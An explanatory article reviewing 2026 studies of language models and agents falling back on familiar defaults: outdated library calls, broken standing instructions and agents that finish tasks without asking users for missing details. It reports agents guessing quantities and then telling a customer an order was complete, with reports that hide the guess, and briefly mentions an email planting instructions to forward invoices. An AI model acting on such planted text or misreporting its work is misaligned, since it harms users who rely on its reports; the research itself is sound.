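In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tracked the public functions in 29 versions of three libraries (PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy) and separated those that stayed the same from those that changed, appeared or disappeared. In one task, models filled in a missing function call in real code. Giving them a description of the function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but adding the required version number brought no further gain, even for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across all tasks, these two models scored 5 to 10 points lower on changing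 functions than on stable ones. The gap was widest for the newest versions and remained when the researchers repeated the PyTorch tests on three models with extended reasoning.

When the models chose a wrong function, they tended to choose a very common one that works in most versions. Such code often runs, so the user gets no warning and an automatic check for missing functions does not catch the error. According to Cipollone and colleagues, the models probably lacked information about what the version required, even though the errors resemble override by frequency. The version number changed the models' answers without making more of them correct.

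A prompt can supply that knowledge. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 older models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, descriptions of 270 library changes and asked for code that used them. They chose changes that postdated the models' training data. When the prompt included only a short description of the change, 25% of the outputs did not use the change at all, compared with 7% when it included the full documentation.

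Even after the researchers added step-by-step reasoning and a self-check, models ignored the change in 195 of the 2,970 outputs. Only 16% of these 195 used nothing but the old function, which is about 1% of all outputs. The true share that reverted to the old function is probably higher, because another 42% left out what the change required, and this can amount to using the old form when the change adds a parameter. Models also ignored changes to existing functions more often than any other kind of change. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts more strongly with what the model has learned.

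### Agents with standing instructions

An agent acts through tools such as email and calendars, so a return to its usual behaviour can affect other people before the user sees it. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in August and September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The 396 tasks used simulated versions of 35 services, such as Gmail and Slack. Each model attempted every task three times under each of five harnesses, the programs that pass messages and tool calls between a model and the services, for a total of 71,280 attempts.

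About half of the tasks came with standing instructions on how to work or report. In 30.6% of the failed attempts at these tasks, the agent failed only because it broke an instruction. Such failures are more common in this test than they would naturally be, because the task writers kept adding instructions until one of three older models failed.

Models most often broke instructions about what to say in the final message, when to ask for clarification, and which procedures to follow. Their failure rates varied widely. GPT-6 Astra broke 1.1% of the requirements about clarification, while GLM 5.2, the best model on procedures, broke 10.0% of the requirements about them.

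One of GLM 5.2's failures may well reflect a default behaviour. The user wanted a link to an album sent to a group chat. The instructions required the message to have exactly two numbered items and end with the link. GLM 5.2 then had to confirm to the user in one sentence, without a summary. It wrote the group message correctly but then summarised its work for the user, as agents usually do. It could evidently follow unusual formatting instructions, so the failure is unlikely to be due to a lack of skill.

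Another 100 tasks needed a detail that only the user knew. The prompt told agents to search the apps and to ask for anything they could not find there. In 29.5% of attempts, the agent finished without consulting the user. Only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5% when the user replied. Gemini 3.5 Flash consulted the user least often, in 48% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra most often, in 96%.

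In one case, a baker's customer wanted to add bread rolls and croissants to an order, but the user had not said how many. Under one harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked for the quantities and recorded 6 rolls and 24 croissants. Under another, it recorded one of each and told the customer the order was complete.

Agents that did not ask filled in missing details in predictable ways. They got the task right 248 times without a reply, and in 169 of these cases their usual choice among the visible options happened to be the one the user wanted. When choosing a playlist, they picked the same title in all 45 of these successes.

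Many failures have other causes. Yang and colleagues classified 50 failures on tasks that required a detail from the user. In 56% the agent guessed, or asked and then ignored the answer, and in 18% it never found information that was available in the apps. The harness can matter too. GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 150 tool calls under one harness looking for something only the user knew, but asked the user under another, which a fixed habit can't explain. The researchers did not examine training data, so their results show how agents tend to behave but not whether pretraining frequency is the reason.

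### When the usual reading should win

Models should not give up their priors whenever a prompt contains something odd. If a user asks for a meeting on 31 November, a model can use the calendar to catch the mistake. If an agent opens an email with instructions to forward all invoices to a new address, the oddity of the request is a good reason for suspicion, since an attacker could easily hijack a model that obeyed every unusual instruction.

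*Inverse IFEval* includes some prompts that the model should follow despite a false statement and others that it should correct. In one, a passage says that H. G. Wells wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles*. The user asks who wrote it according to the passage and adds "Do not correct any information", so the right answer is Wells. In another, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the user asks for the total after 20 days. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519, so the model should object. A model that always follows the prompt or always corrects it will get one of these questions wrong, just as a model that treats every riddle as a trick gets the altered riddles wrong.

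The source of an instruction matters before its content does. A sentence inside an email or web page is material for the task, and an agent should report a suspicious one to the user and not act on it. When the odd request comes from the user, the model has three reasonable responses:

- Follow it literally if the user has made the intention clear, or if a mistake would be easy to undo. A request to keep the errors in a quotation needs no discussion.
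- Follow it and flag the oddity if the wording may be a slip but doing as asked is harmless. A model that copies a misspelled name can add that it kept the spelling.
- Ask first if a detail is missing, or if the possible readings lead to different actions and the wrong one would be hard to reverse.

A rough rule is to ask when

chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of the question

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an odd instruction has a 5% chance of being a slip, and that answering a question takes the user one minute. If a wrong choice of format takes five minutes to fix, the expected loss is 15 seconds, which is less than the minute a question would take, so the model should proceed. It should ask before making a payment that would take ten hours to recover from a wrong account, because the expected loss is then 30 minutes. Asking about everything would defeat the purpose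 of an agent, and some standing instructions in *MultiVerse* tell agents to proceed without asking.

A useful flag has to state what the model assumed. In the bakery case, the final report listed the rolls and croissants without quantities, so the user could not see the error. Silent correction also hides the model's assumption. This is harmless when a user types "wirte a letter", but not when the supposed error is in text the user wants copied.

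### Training on unusual instructions

Developers could add more unusual requests to post-training, but there is little direct evidence of how well this works. The *Inverse IFEval* team sampled 32 answers to each question and kept the best one, without training a model. Four of the five models they tested this way scored close to 90 or higher, and they conclude that suitable post-training would probably bring large gains.

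The result shows that the models can sometimes produce the right answer, but not that training would make them reliable or help with kinds of request missing from the training data. For example, training an image model on more pictures of clocks showing unusual times did not teach it to draw clocks correctly from a time given as text. Training only on unusual requests that a model should follow could also make it worse at noticing false premises, so the training examples should include similar requests that it should object to.

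### Checks and external tools

Sampling many answers is more directly useful when software can check them. A short program can look for list markers, compare a copied passage with its source letter by letter, run code in the required version, or block an agent from sending anything until the user has replied. If an answer fails, the program can request another. If each attempt independently had a 40% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). The gain would be smaller when the model has a strong default, because it tends to repeat the same mistake.

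The measured effects come mostly from coding, where checks are easiest:

| Remedy | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message from a failed test, then another attempt | Problems solved by GPT-4.1, Misra and colleagues | 48.5% | 63.4% |
| Retrieved documentation | The same | 48.5% | 58.5% |
| A place to run code | Problems solved by a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent with web search, Misra and colleagues | 41.7% | 55.3% |
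| Full documentation in the prompt | Code that ran, average of 11 models, Ashik and colleagues | 42.6% | 66.4% |
| Self-check, added to documentation and step-by-step reasoning | The same | 67.9% | 73.9% |

(The last two rows count only code that at least partly adopted the change.)

The models that Misra and colleagues tested scored 11 to 34 points higher after a second attempt with error messages. This gain overstates the effect of the messages, because the researchers retried only the failed problems and did not test a second attempt without a message. GPT-4.1 also used the functions in the reference solution only slightly more often after seeing the messages (48.3% of answers, up from 46.8%), so many of the repairs probably had little to do with finding the right function for the version.

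Feedback from a check also improves mainly what the check measures. GPT-4.1's success rose by 28 points on the test that supplied the error messages, but by 15 on the hidden tests. Similarly, a program that looks only for bullet points would miss a numbered list.

Documentation helps much as a reference drawing helped image models with clocks, because it supplies something the model could not work out from the instruction. But even with documentation, more than 40% of the *GitChameleon 2.0* problems remained unsolved. Other aids were less consistent. Letting one Gemini 1.5 Pro agent run code lowered its score from 46.5% to 44.4%, and step-by-step prompting raised o3-mini's score by 6 points but lowered o1's by 10.

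A tool also has no effect if the model doesn't use it. Cipollone and colleagues point out that an agent looks up documentation only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge, and it has no reason to look when familiar code runs. For requests that depart from common practice, having the surrounding software fetch the documentation and run the checks every time is therefore safer than leaving that decision to the model.
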